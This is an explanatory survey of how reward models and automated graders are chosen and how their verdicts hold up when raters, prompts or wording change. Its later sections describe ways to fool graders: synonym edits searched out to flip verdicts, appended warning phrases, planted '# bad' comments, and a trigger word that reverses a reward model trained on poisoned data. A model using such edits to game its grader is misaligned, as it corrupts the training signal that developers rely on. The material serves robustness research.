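# Choosing reward models and automated graders that hold up when raters or prompts change

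## What reward models and automated graders are, and how one is chosen

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt, in place of a human rater. Developers train it on the preferences of people or other AI systems. "Automated grader", or "judge", is a broader term that also covers general language models prompted to rate or compare outputs. Developers use graders because human judgement is slow and costly, and a language model in training produces far more text than any panel of raters could read in time.

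A developer usually has several candidate graders and picks the one that agrees best with one group of raters on one set of prompts. The chosen grader then scores other prompts on behalf of other people, and the original test may not have measured how well it does that.

### Preference comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

Most graders are based on comparisons, in which a rater reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Some collection schemes also let raters declare a tie, say how strong their preference is, or rank four or more responses, as Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) explain in *RewardBench*, an early public test suite for reward models. Whatever the scheme, the data usually become triples of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one.

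Oprea and Bâra (2026) point out in *Preference learning in shades of gray* that a rater weighs helpfulness, correctness, safety and tone together, but the model in training receives only which response the rater preferred. Often both responses are flawed and one is slightly less so. They trained ten language models as reward models on HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons from Anthropic, and none reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding four measured features, including the length of the response and whether it was a refusal, raised the best result to 0.84.

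The usual way to get from comparisons to scores is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each response has one hidden score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring response a to response b depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training makes the raters' choices as probable as possible under the reward model by minimising −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the triples. The loss is about 0.13 if the model scores the chosen response 2 points higher than the rejected one, so the example changes the model little. When the chosen response is 2 points behind, the loss is about 2.13 and the correction is large.

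Predicted preferences depend only on the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 to every one of those scores leaves the predictions unchanged. Training does not put scores for different prompts on a common scale, so a response that scores 3 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 1 on another.

The formula also allows only one score per response. Suppose half the raters prefer a to b nine times in ten, and the other half prefer b to a nine times in ten. The pooled data show an even split, so the best-fitting model gives a and b the same score and predicts that raters are indifferent, even though every rater has a clear preference. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) formalize this in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In their formulation, each user has their own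 reward function, the target is the average over the population, and the learned score is a proxy for that average, estimated from a limited set of comparisons.

### Three types of grader

The scalar reward model is the classic type. A developer takes a language model, replaces the part that predicts the next word with a small layer that outputs one number, and trains the result with the Bradley-Terry loss.

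A language-model judge needs no such change to the model. The developer writes an instruction, adds the prompt and the responses, and reads the model's verdict. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduces a well-known instruction from the chat evaluation MT-Bench. The model must compare two answers for helpfulness, accuracy and depth, ignore their order and length, explain its choice briefly, and then output A or B for the better answer or C for a tie. Developers first relied on prompting alone. They later began to train models specifically for judging, most recently with reinforcement learning, according to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026). Researchers call both prompted and trained judges generative reward models.

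The third type is a by-product. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train a language model on preference triples without building a reward model first. They start from the standard objective, which is to maximise reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from a reference model (normally the model before preference training). The best possible model under that objective gives each response its reference probability multiplied by e^(r/β), divided by a constant Z that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

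r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x),

where π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives to response y on prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's probability. Z is hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, and under Bradley-Terry anything that depends only on the prompt cancels. What remains is an implicit reward: a response scores high if preference training made it more likely. Any model trained this way can therefore serve as a grader, provided its reference model is available.

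It is not settled whether scalar models or judges agree better with raters. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* describes generative models as more accurate, while Lambert, in the September 2026 edition of his book, says they do worse than scalar models on reward-model tests. The published results are more mixed than either claim. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 100 graders in *RewardBench 2*. A scalar model came first with an average of 84.1, and two judges followed at 82.1 and 80.5. Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro, with only a prompt, had the best mathematics score among the leaders. General-purpose models have improved a good deal since then, so that ranking is dated.

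How a developer asks a judge to score responses may matter as much as the type of judge. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) uses prompts that each call for one of four differently styled responses, and tests whether graders rank the right one higher. The same small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was run with four scoring methods, and its accuracy ranged from 43.8% to 66.8%. The lowest accuracy came from rating each response on its own. It is worse than guessing, probably because such ratings often tie and the measure counts a tie as an error.

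The evidence on implicit rewards is less favourable and more consistent. In the same test, a scalar model from the Tulu 3 family scored 62.7%, while a preference-trained model from the same family scored 55.4%. Lambert and colleagues found a similar result in 2024. On older sets of human preferences, a 70-billion-parameter model with an implicit reward scored 52.8%, while much smaller scalar models scored about 74%.

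### What graders do

Reward models are named for their role in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where they supply the training signal. The language model generates responses, the grader scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with the drift penalty described above.

Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged. The model writes n responses to a prompt, and the user receives the one with the highest score.

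Filtering data works much the same way, except that the highest-scoring responses become training examples. Lambert reports that successful uses have drawn 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt. The developer can keep the top response to each prompt or the top responses overall. In Lambert's example, with five prompts and four responses to each, keeping the five best overall takes two responses from one prompt and none from another. Keeping the top responses overall requires comparing scores across prompts, and Bradley-Terry training doesn't determine how those scores compare.

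Graders also evaluate finished models. A grader compares two systems' answers to a fixed list of prompts, and the share of wins becomes a published result.

### The selection problem as a table

Performance on all of these jobs is commonly measured by agreement with raters. For pairs of responses, agreement is the share of comparisons in which the grader scores the response the raters chose above the one they rejected. Guessing gives 50%. The highest achievable agreement is often well below 100% because raters disagree with each other. Lambert and colleagues put this ceiling at 60% to 70% for some widely used preference sets.

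Agreement is always measured with particular raters on particular prompts. Each combination of a rater population and a prompt set is an environment, so the selection problem can be laid out as a table with candidate graders in the rows and environments in the columns. Public benchmarks already have roughly this form. Malik and colleagues list each grader's score in six domains, such as factuality, mathematics and safety, and rank graders by the plain average. The prompts and the skill tested differ between columns, but the raters do not, because most items have an answer that the benchmark's makers have checked.

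An invented example adds the missing dimension. A company has labels from a paid panel and from ordinary users of its product. Each group has judged responses to everyday prompts and to specialist ones, say on tax or medication. Four candidates have the following agreement, in percent:

| Grader | Paid panel, everyday prompts | Paid panel, specialist prompts | Ordinary users, everyday prompts | Ordinary users, specialist prompts | Mean |
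|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 84 | 78 | 60 | 78 |
| B | 78 | 76 | 74 | 72 | 75 |
| C | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| D | 86 | 80 | 74 | 68 | 77 |

Grader A does very well with the panel but poorly with ordinary users who ask specialist questions. B is mediocre but consistent, and D falls between A and B. C always prefers the longer response, which works better than chance because raters slightly prefer longer responses. The table includes C as a control grader, a deliberately useless candidate that any sound selection rule should reject.

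### Choosing by the average

The usual rule is to choose the candidate with the highest mean. Here that is A, whose mean of 78 is one point above D's, even though A's lowest figure is 60 and D's is 68. The control ranks last, as it should.

The agreement the company can expect from a grader is the average of its agreement figures in the four environments, weighted by the share w of future comparisons that will come from each. If the four shares are equal, this is the plain mean, so choosing the grader with the highest mean gives the fewest expected mistakes in total. The mean also uses every label the company has collected, which makes it less noisy than the figure for any single environment.

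Some evidence suggests that a reward model's average benchmark score predicts how well it performs in use. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between a model's average on their benchmark and its results when it picked the best of 16 responses on separate tasks. The link looks weaker when reward models are used for training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on building a reasoning model, found that a reward model with a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily produce a better language model.

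The argument depends heavily on the shares, though. Suppose ordinary users with specialist prompts make up a share s of future use, and the other three environments split the rest equally. Across those three, A averages 84, D 80 and B 76. A then has the highest expected agreement if s is below one third, D if s is between one third and one half, and B if s is above one half. The company's test set s at one quarter only because there were four columns.

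The mix in this example is open to a more basic doubt, because the paid panel does not use the product. If the grader is meant to stand in for ordinary users, both panel columns should have a weight of zero. With equal numbers of everyday and specialist prompts, expected agreement is then 69 for A, 71 for D and 73 for B. This reverses the ranking, although no grader's behavior has changed. A would still rank first if fewer than one in four prompts were specialist.

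Real benchmarks involve the same sort of choice. The overall score in the first RewardBench is a weighted average of five sections. Lambert and colleagues gave half weight to the section drawn from older preference sets because they considered it noisy and its tasks not clearly defined. That is defensible, but it discounts much of the benchmark's ordinary human preference data and affects the ranking. StableLM 2 12B Chat, a model with an implicit reward, scored 77.4 overall, just ahead of a scalar model based on Mistral 7B, at 76.9. With equal weights, the scalar model would have led 76.7 to 74.5.

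On *RewardBench 2*, the winning scalar model leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by 84.1 to 79.5 when all six domains have equal weight, but trails it by 77.6 to 89.8 in mathematics. Gemini overtakes it once mathematics makes up about 40% of the total, with the other five domains sharing the rest equally. A company that grades homework could easily need to give mathematics more weight than that.

Anyone who selects a grader by its average is therefore also forecasting who will use it and what they will ask. A company with good records of its own traffic can make that forecast explicit and weight the columns to match. Without such records, it might prefer a rule that does not depend on the mix of users and prompts. It could favour graders whose agreement varies little between environments (the variance criterion), rank them by their lowest figure (the worst-group criterion), or look at how far each falls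 short of what was attainable (regret).

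## Changed prompts, changed raters, and what should stay the same

The variance, worst-group and regret rules all compare a grader's agreement in one environment with its agreement in another. Environments can differ in prompts, raters or both, and the same drop in agreement means something different in each case.

### Prompts, responses and labels

A preference comparison comes about in three steps. A prompt x arrives, one or more models write a pair of responses y, and a rater r picks one of them, which produces a label s. For a given rater, the probability of the whole record is the product

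p(x) × p(y | x) × p(s | x, y, r).

Prompt shift is a change in p(x), which happens when users ask about other subjects or phrase the same requests differently. Response shift is a change in p(y | x), for instance because a newer model writes the answers or training against the grader has altered the model. Rater shift is a change in who r is, which changes the label that the same prompt and responses are likely to receive.

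In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) write out this product separately for each group of raters, as part of a method for making preference training robust to changes in the mix of groups, in each group's prompts and in each group's labels. The method holds the responses fixed because a stored dataset contains a fixed set of them, but the responses can change when a grader is in use. Their notation also shows why a pure rater shift is rare in practice. Each group has its own prompts as well as its own preferences, so if older users ask more about medication, a growing share of older users changes p(x) too.

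*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method, which trains against the worst distribution within a set distance of the training data. Its motivating example is a rater shift in which most of the training population favours one completion, but the population that later uses the model favours the other. Because the method uses a single distance for the whole distribution, a developer cannot use that distance to identify which part has changed, such as the prompts or the raters.

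Labels may shift even when the raters stay the same. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that sustained stress or distressing work could change what raters reward. If the effect persists and shifts labels in one direction, collecting more labels under the same conditions will not average it out. The paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis but reports no measurements yet.

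To learn which factor matters, an experimenter has to change one and hold the others fixed. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) translated only the prompts, only the responses, or both, and kept the original labels. They found that translating the responses harmed the reward models' performance more than translating the prompts.

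Many tests change the prompts, responses and raters all at once. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one public preference dataset and tested them on others. Prompts average 565 tokens (word fragments) in HelpSteer3 and 162 in Anthropic Helpful, and the preferred responses average 389 and 56. The labels are graded judgements from several annotators in HelpSteer3, people's choices between two responses in Anthropic Helpful, and GPT-4 ratings in UltraFeedback. Le, Cao and colleagues rightly caution that a drop between such datasets cannot be attributed to any one of these differences.

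### Three meanings of "the scores hold"

A developer who reports that a grader's scores hold up may mean that the scores stay the same, that the grader's agreement with raters stays the same, or that the grader keeps its rank among the candidates. Any one of these can be true while the other two are false. In the following invented example, two graders, P and Q, are tested on 100 comparisons and then on the same comparisons after a change.

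| Situation | P's scores | P's agreement | Q's agreement | What holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | (baseline) | 80 | 75 | (baseline) |
| New raters, same prompts and responses | Same | 62 | 71 | Scores only |
| Prompts reworded with a polite opening | All 2 points higher | 80 | 84 | P's agreement only |
| Prompts reworded with many typing errors | Changed unevenly | 68 | 63 | Ranking only |

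The new raters reverse 24 of the 100 labels, but the scores P and Q assign don't change. P had matched 21 of those 24 labels, so it loses 21 matches and gains 3. Q had matched 14, so it loses 14 and gains 10, and overtakes P.

The polite opening adds 2 points to P's scores for both responses on every prompt, so the gaps between responses and P's verdicts stay the same. Q happens to do better with polite prompts. A developer who discards every response that P scores below 3 would still notice the change in P's scores.

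With the typing errors, both graders get worse by 12 points. P is still better than Q, so the drop doesn't affect the choice between them.

Changing the test set can reverse the ranking of real graders. Le and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HelpSteer3 comparisons that a much smaller model had labelled. With ordinary training, it agreed with 75.7% of the labels on HelpSteer3's test set and 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful. With SEAM, in which the Llama model writes rationales before the smaller model chooses a label, the figures work out to about 58% and 63%. Anyone choosing on HelpSteer3 alone would have rejected SEAM, which scored 17 points lower there, and ended up with a grader that scored more than 8 points lower on Anthropic Helpful.

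### Why rewording and new raters are different tests

Suppose someone rewords a prompt without changing its meaning, and the two responses and the raters stay the same. The raters have no reason to change their choice, so the correct label stays the same too. If the grader now ranks the other response higher, one of its two rankings must be wrong, and we can tell this without collecting a new label. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses the term "preference instability" for cases where a meaning-preserving change flips a reward model's preference.

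If a grader's verdict flips between the two wordings on a share f of comparisons, its average agreement over both wordings cannot exceed 1 − f/2. A grader that flips on 20% of comparisons can therefore reach 90% at best. Stability helps, but it is not enough, because the control grader that always prefers the longer response never flips either.

The argument depends on the meaning staying the same. LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced words at random, and they acknowledge that after heavy changes it is unclear whether the original label still applies. Even a small change can matter. Adding "I'm twelve" to a request to explain inflation probably changes which explanation is better. When the prompts are new rather than reworded, there is no earlier verdict to preserve, but the raters' standards are the same, so the grader should still agree with the raters.

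A standard grader takes only a prompt and a response as input, so replacing the raters while keeping the prompts and responses doesn't change its scores, whether the grader is good or useless. This does no harm if the new raters share the old ones' standards. If they want different answers, the scores stay the same only because the grader's input contains nothing about the raters.

Suppose the old and new raters give opposite labels on a share d of comparisons. A grader that gives the same verdict whichever group is rating can match only one group on each of these comparisons, so its average agreement with the two groups cannot exceed 1 − d/2.

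This limit has the same form as the one for rewording, but the remedy is the opposite. A steadier grader removes the loss from rewording, because the raters' judgments stay the same and only the grader's scores vary. New raters judge differently while the grader's scores stay the same, so only giving the grader information about the rater can remove that loss.

How a grader should treat new raters depends largely on whether they have a different right answer or are just making different mistakes. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) states the usual assumption that a response has one true utility and each annotator adds a random bias to it. On that view, a grader should ignore disagreement. In *DARC*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead assume that satisfaction with a response varies across users and that annotators often disagree for systematic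 reasons.

What rater disagreement means depends on the prompt. If two raters disagree about a sum, at least one is wrong, and a grader should not be marked down for sticking to the correct answer. But two raters who disagree about whether a condolence letter should mention religion may both be right about what they would want to receive. Low agreement between a grader and new raters is hard to interpret until these two kinds of prompt are separated.

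### A coin toss between two groups

Suppose a product has two equally large groups of users who agree on 70 of every 100 comparisons and want opposite answers on the other 30. A grader gets all the undisputed comparisons right but has no information about which group a user belongs to. On a disputed comparison, it gives group 1's answer with probability q.

Its expected agreement is 70 + 30q with group 1 and 100 − 30q with group 2. The mean is 85 for every q, which is the highest mean a grader can achieve without group information.

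| Rule for disputed comparisons | Group 1 | Group 2 | Mean | Standard deviation | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always group 1's answer | 100 | 70 | 85 | 15 | 70 |
| Coin toss | 85 | 85 | 85 | 0 | 85 |

Choosing by the mean gives no reason to pick either grader. The variance criterion and the worst-group criterion both pick the coin.

The means are equal only when the groups are the same size. If group 1 makes up 60% of users, always giving group 1's answer produces a weighted mean of 88, against 85 for the coin. At 90%, the means are 97 and 85, and the coin lowers the score by 15 points for nine users in ten while raising it by 15 for the tenth.

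When the groups are equal, there is a reasonable case for the coin, because neither group has the better claim and no verdict can satisfy both. If the grader always gives group 1's answer, group 2 loses every dispute, and a language model trained on those scores learns only group 1's side. With the coin, each group wins about half the disputes. Over thousands of comparisons, this comes close to taking turns, which people often accept when they can't all have their way.

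A grader that settles disputed questions by coin toss gives users verdicts that have nothing to do with what they asked. If it tosses again for each wording, its verdict also flips on half the disputed comparisons, or 15% of the total. A grader that looks ideal in a comparison between rater groups would therefore look defective in a test of paraphrase consistency.

The coin also gives every dispute the same weight. Group 1 might care mostly about 15 of the disputed comparisons, which concern medical caution, and group 2 about the other 15, which concern tone. A grader that follows each group where it cares most would have the same agreement figures as the coin, 85 and 85, but it would be consistent and there would be a reason for each of its verdicts. The coin's fairness therefore seems to lie in the even split, which a grader can achieve without randomness. The coin still has the advantage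 that nobody has to decide which disputes matter to whom, a decision that a developer could easily get wrong or bend towards a favoured group.

Ordinary training can unintentionally produce a reward model that decides some comparisons almost by coin flip. When raters with opposing preferences leave a Bradley-Terry model with a near-tie between two responses, chance variation in the sample decides which one scores slightly higher, so the ranking is arbitrary even though it is repeatable.

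Other responses in the data can also break the tie. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) shows that, with unlimited comparisons and a flexible enough model, Bradley-Terry learning ranks responses by their Borda count. The Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by how it fares against all the others.

Suppose group 1 ranks three responses a, b, c and group 2 ranks them b, c, a. Compared only with each other, a and b tie. But everyone prefers b to c, while only group 1 prefers a to c, so b has the higher Borda count if the data contain every pair equally often. This is sensible, since nobody ranks b last and half the users rank a last, but without c in the data, the model would return to a tie between a and b.

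### The irreducible error of a single Bradley-Terry model

The coin-toss example counts right and wrong verdicts. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, prove a related result about the training loss. They assume that the population consists of K subgroups, that each follows its own Bradley-Terry model, and that every subgroup supplies at least a share ρ of the labels on every prompt. Then for any single reward function, however large the model and the dataset,

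loss ≥ 2ρK × (variance of the subgroups' preference probabilities) + H.

H stands for the randomness of choices within each subgroup, which would remain even if the model knew who was choosing.

The proof splits the loss into H and a mismatch term for each subgroup. The mismatch is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the subgroup's probability of preferring a response and the model's single prediction. By Pinsker's inequality, this divergence is at least twice the squared gap between the two probabilities. The average squared gap across subgroups is smallest when the prediction equals the mean of their probabilities, and that minimum is the variance of those probabilities.

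If one subgroup prefers response a 90% of the time and an equally large one prefers it 10% of the time, the variance is 0.16 and 2ρK is 2, so the loss must exceed H by at least 0.32. The best single prediction is 50%, and its loss exceeds H by about 0.37.

The published theorem needs a small correction. It averages each subgroup's probability over pairs of responses before taking the variance. If both responses are independent draws from the same language model, as the paper assumes, this average is 50% for every subgroup by symmetry, so the variance term is zero. Taking the variance for each pair and then averaging fixes this, and the rest of the proof still works.

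More important for choosing a grader, the result is about loss, not agreement. Suppose one subgroup prefers option *a* 90% of the time and the other prefers it 60% of the time. A single model cannot match both probabilities, so some loss is unavoidable. But it still ranks *a* first, which is the majority choice in both subgroups, and knowing the subgroup would not change that ranking. Agreement suffers only where the subgroup majorities prefer different options.

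### Alternatives to one grader for everyone

The obvious way to exceed the limit of 85 is to tell the grader who the user is or what that user wants. In the coin-toss example, such a grader could reach 100 with both groups.

Shen and colleagues tried a version of this by attaching several scoring heads to a frozen 3-billion-parameter reward model and training a small router to weight the heads according to the prompt. They then trained the router on 50 examples per criterion, each with a description of what the user wanted. On RPR, a dataset whose comparisons each name a criterion such as humour or scientific rigour, the routed model scored 82.2% on average, compared with 65.9% for a single reward model.

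That gap probably overstates the benefit. The training data excluded pairs on which all criteria favoured the same response, so the single model learned from unusually contradictory data. When both kinds of model were trained on a large general collection instead, the single model scored 80.0% on RPR and the routed one about 81%. The subgroups in these tests were quality criteria, not groups of people.

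Results are less encouraging when graders are tested on individual users' preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) pairs responses of equal general quality that differ only in how well they meet a particular user's needs, and leading reward models had trouble picking the better one. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models trained to judge personalized responses reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings, and the stronger prompted judges did about as well. Those reward models were small, and trained annotators agreed only moderately with each other, so the low correlation is not entirely due to the graders.

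Telling a grader about the user also carries a risk. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite earlier work in which people tended to prefer responses that matched a user's stated views. A grader that learns this preference could score factual answers by whether the user will like them.

A company could instead keep a separate grader for each group. This requires enough labels from every group and a way to tell which group a user belongs to when a request comes in. It also doesn't resolve disagreement within each group, so the coin-toss problem remains on a smaller scale.

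If nobody recorded which group each rater belonged to, it may be impossible to recover this from the comparisons. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise preferences alone do not identify the hidden types of rater behind them, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. An even split on a single pair could come from opposed camps or from indifferent raters. Choosing between the two responses at random is harmless if raters hardly care, but fails half the users if they belong to opposed camps. In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) similarly point out that one cannot distinguish a polarizing response from a broadly acceptable one from an average alone.

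When several responses are available, a developer can also look for one that both groups accept. Zou and colleagues do this by replacing a response's mean rating with

V = −(1/β) log( average of e^(−βR) ),

where R is a user's rating and a larger β gives more weight to low ratings. Suppose half the users give a response 10 and half give it 2, while everyone gives another response 6. Both have a mean of 6. With β = 1, the divisive response has a V of about 2.7 and the other keeps its 6, so the developer would choose the response that everyone rated 6. This method needs ratings from several people, or a good estimate of how much they would disagree, and it cannot help if every available response is one that half the users reject.

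## What happens to scores when prompts change

A prompt can change in topic, wording or language. The evidence is strongest for wording. Several experiments show graders reversing correct verdicts after changes that preserve the meaning, though most of these experiments reword the responses as well as the prompt. There is plenty of data on language, at least for prompted judges, but little of it includes human ratings to check the scores against. Developers probably encounter new topics more often than the other changes, but the best-controlled test of new topics used a single small model.

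### Translated and scrambled prompts

LeVine and colleagues ran their 2023 translation experiment on an open-source reward model trained to compare summaries. The prompt was the text to summarise, and they translated into French, Spanish and German.

They measured calibration as well as accuracy. The Bradley-Terry probability is the model's confidence in its verdict. If a model is 80% confident in each of 100 verdicts, about 80 of them should be right. To calculate the calibration error, they sorted the verdicts into ten bands of confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy.

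| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3 | 14.5 |
| Translated | English | 70.3 | 10.8 |
| English | Translated | 65.7 | 20.0 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4 | 19.8 |

Translating the prompts lowered accuracy by 2 points and slightly improved calibration. Translating the responses lowered accuracy by more than 6 points and made the model overconfident, so a developer who sends only low-confidence comparisons to a human would miss many of the extra errors.

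When LeVine and colleagues scrambled the words instead, even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than they expected. They conclude that reward models are fairly insensitive to unfamiliar prompts. A less comforting reading is that this model scored the summaries largely without using the source text, which makes it impossible to judge whether a summary is faithful. Like the control grader, such a model looks stable however the prompt changes.

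They also tried to flag unfamiliar inputs using only the two responses' scores, by computing −log(e^r₁ + e^r₂), which is high when both scores are low. The area under the ROC curve was 0.63 for translated prompts and 0.73 for translated responses. This partial success is slightly surprising because Bradley-Terry training does not determine the general level of scores on a prompt.

### New topics

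*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) has the cleanest design for testing a change of topic. The researchers trained graders on comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, then tested them on summaries of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The same labellers had judged all three sets, so a difference in raters cannot explain the result. The scalar reward model was more accurate on the news summaries than the implicit reward of a preference-trained model. Both graders started from the same 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and one small model and one pair of subjects are too little to generalise far from.

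A new topic also changes the responses. A summary of a news story reads differently from a summary of a Reddit post, even if the same system writes both. In the earlier experiment, translating the responses caused a larger loss than translating the prompts, so the 2-point loss from translated prompts probably understates the loss a new topic can cause.

Lin and colleagues also ran a larger but less controlled comparison. They trained three language models on each of three preference datasets, once as scalar reward models and once with direct preference optimization (DPO), and tested each grader on its own dataset and five others. Averaged over the nine combinations, the scalar models' accuracy fell from 76.6% on their own datasets to 66.3% on the others, and the accuracy of the DPO models' implicit rewards fell from 76.7% to 63.5%. As in the tests by Le and colleagues, the prompts, responses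 and labels all change at once, so we can't tell how much of either drop comes from the prompts.

The comparison between the two types of grader is still fair, because both faced the same changes. But choosing a grader by its scores on familiar data can favor the one that does worse on unfamiliar data. With a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on HH-RLHF, the implicit reward scored 75.3% on HH-RLHF against the scalar reward's 71.7%, but 66.3% against 68.3% on the other datasets. The implicit reward did not always do worse on unfamiliar data. When trained on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, the 2-billion-parameter version scored about a point higher than its scalar counterpart on two of the five unfamiliar datasets.

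### New wording

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters the comparisons in RewardBench in 28 ways that should leave the correct ranking unchanged. Some alterations follow a fixed template, such as putting ten quotation marks before and after both the prompt and the response. Others imitate everyday noise by paraphrasing the text with a language model, adding typing errors, or converting the text to speech and transcribing it again. The rest target particular skills, for example by renaming the variables in a Python program without affecting what it does.

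Seven scalar reward models and three generative ones, all near the top of RewardBench when they were tested, each lost accuracy when the comparisons were altered. Larger models were no steadier than smaller ones. The scalar model that was best on the original comparisons lost first place after 18 of the 28 alterations, so a developer choosing among the seven scalar models could easily have picked a different one.

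Accuracy fell below 50% under some of the more adversarial alterations. To do worse than guessing, a grader must be following a cue that now points to the wrong response. One alteration is designed to plant such a cue by adding the comment "# bad" to every line of the better program and "# good" to every line of the worse one.

A grader can pick up a cue that nobody added deliberately. In RewardBench's mathematics items, the final answer is always in a box in the correct solution and under a heading in the incorrect one. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%, so some of its original accuracy evidently came from recognising the box.

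Much of the damage in these results may come from response shift rather than from changes to the prompts. Some alterations, such as adding a jailbreak (text meant to get a model to break its safety rules), affect only the prompt. Many others, including the paraphrases and typing errors, change the responses as well, and swapping the answer format changes only the responses.

### Training a grader to ignore paraphrases

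Wu and colleagues also tried to train the problem away. Their data gave each response y a human score s, and they had a language model write a paraphrase y′ of each response. They then minimised

(r(x, y) − s)² + α (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))².

The first term fits the human score. The second penalises the model for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently, and α, which they set to 10, controls the strength of that penalty. They paraphrased only the responses because paraphrasing prompts had worked less well in early trials.

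The table shows percent accuracy on four parts of the benchmark. "Chat Hard" consists of conversations where the responses differ subtly. The published losses use unrounded figures.

| Subset | Standard model, original | Standard model, altered | Loss | Paraphrase-trained, original | Paraphrase-trained, altered | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 15.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 | 7.9 |
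| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 16.6 | 66.4 | 57.7 | 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 9.2 | 78.9 | 73.1 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 20.7 | 84.9 | 69.1 | 15.8 |

With paraphrase training, the drop in Chat Hard score from original to altered comparisons roughly halves. The model gained 3.6 points on the altered comparisons but lost 4.2 on the originals, so more than half of the apparent gain in robustness comes from doing worse on the originals.

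Wu and colleagues would reply that cues like the box inflate accuracy on the originals, so accuracy on altered comparisons is the better guide. That is reasonable for three of the four subsets, but it doesn't justify preferring the paraphrase-trained model on safety, where that model is less accurate on both the original and altered comparisons. Its accuracy drops less between the two, so a developer who chose the model with the smaller drop would get the less accurate grader.

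The benefit extended beyond paraphrases. On Chat Hard, the loss from all the other alterations fell from 17.1 to 8.9 points, while the loss from paraphrasing fell only from 6.6 to 6.4. When each model chose the best of 64 responses, the paraphrase-trained model's choices won up to 59% of comparisons against the standard model's. The same language model judged those comparisons and wrote the training paraphrases, so some of that margin could reflect preferences in phrasing that it shares with the paraphrase-trained model.

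### Rewordings chosen to fool the grader

Wu's alterations were fixed in advance and did not depend on the grader. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* looks for the changes that a particular grader cannot handle. Let h be the score people would really give and r the reward model's score. Suppose people prefer response a to response b on prompt x, and some edit turns these into x′, a′ and b′. The edit preserves meaning if the responses keep their substance and people still prefer a′, so that h(x, a) > h(x, b) and h(x′, a′) > h(x′, b′). The reward model is unstable on this comparison if at least one such edit exists for which

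r(x, a) > r(x, b) but r(x′, a′) < r(x′, b′).

"At least one" makes this a demanding standard, because a grader that keeps its verdict under a thousand rewordings but changes it on the next counts as unstable. The standard suits settings where something is searching for the grader's weak points, as a language model in training effectively does. It is less informative about users who happen to phrase things differently.

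The paper's search method measures how strongly each word in the responses affects the score, has GPT-4o replace the most influential words with near-synonyms, and repeats this until the verdict flips. A cruder method appends a warning that the response may be harmful or misleading to the better response, and a reassurance that it is safe to the worse one. Many human readers would also be put off by such a warning, so it is debatable whether this method preserves the human preference, as the definition requires. Only the third method changes the prompt, by inserting a trigger word that reverses the verdicts of a reward model deliberately trained on poisoned data.

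The reported accuracy drops from 100% to 0% because the test set contains only comparisons that the model first got right and then got wrong after an edit. These figures don't measure how common such comparisons are.

The paper's repair method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the reward model's internal activity as a large set of features, few of which are active at once. A correction learned from those features then adjusts the score. Across four reward models and two datasets, it restored between 81% and 100% of the verdicts flipped by appended phrases, but between 21% and 82% of those flipped by synonyms. The correction probably works better on appended phrases because they affect the reward model's internal activity in much the same way each time, while the effects of synonyms vary.

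### The judge's own instructions

For a language-model judge, "prompt" can mean the user's request or the judge's instructions. The instructions are part of the grader, so rewriting them adds a row to the table of candidates. A new set of user prompts adds a column.

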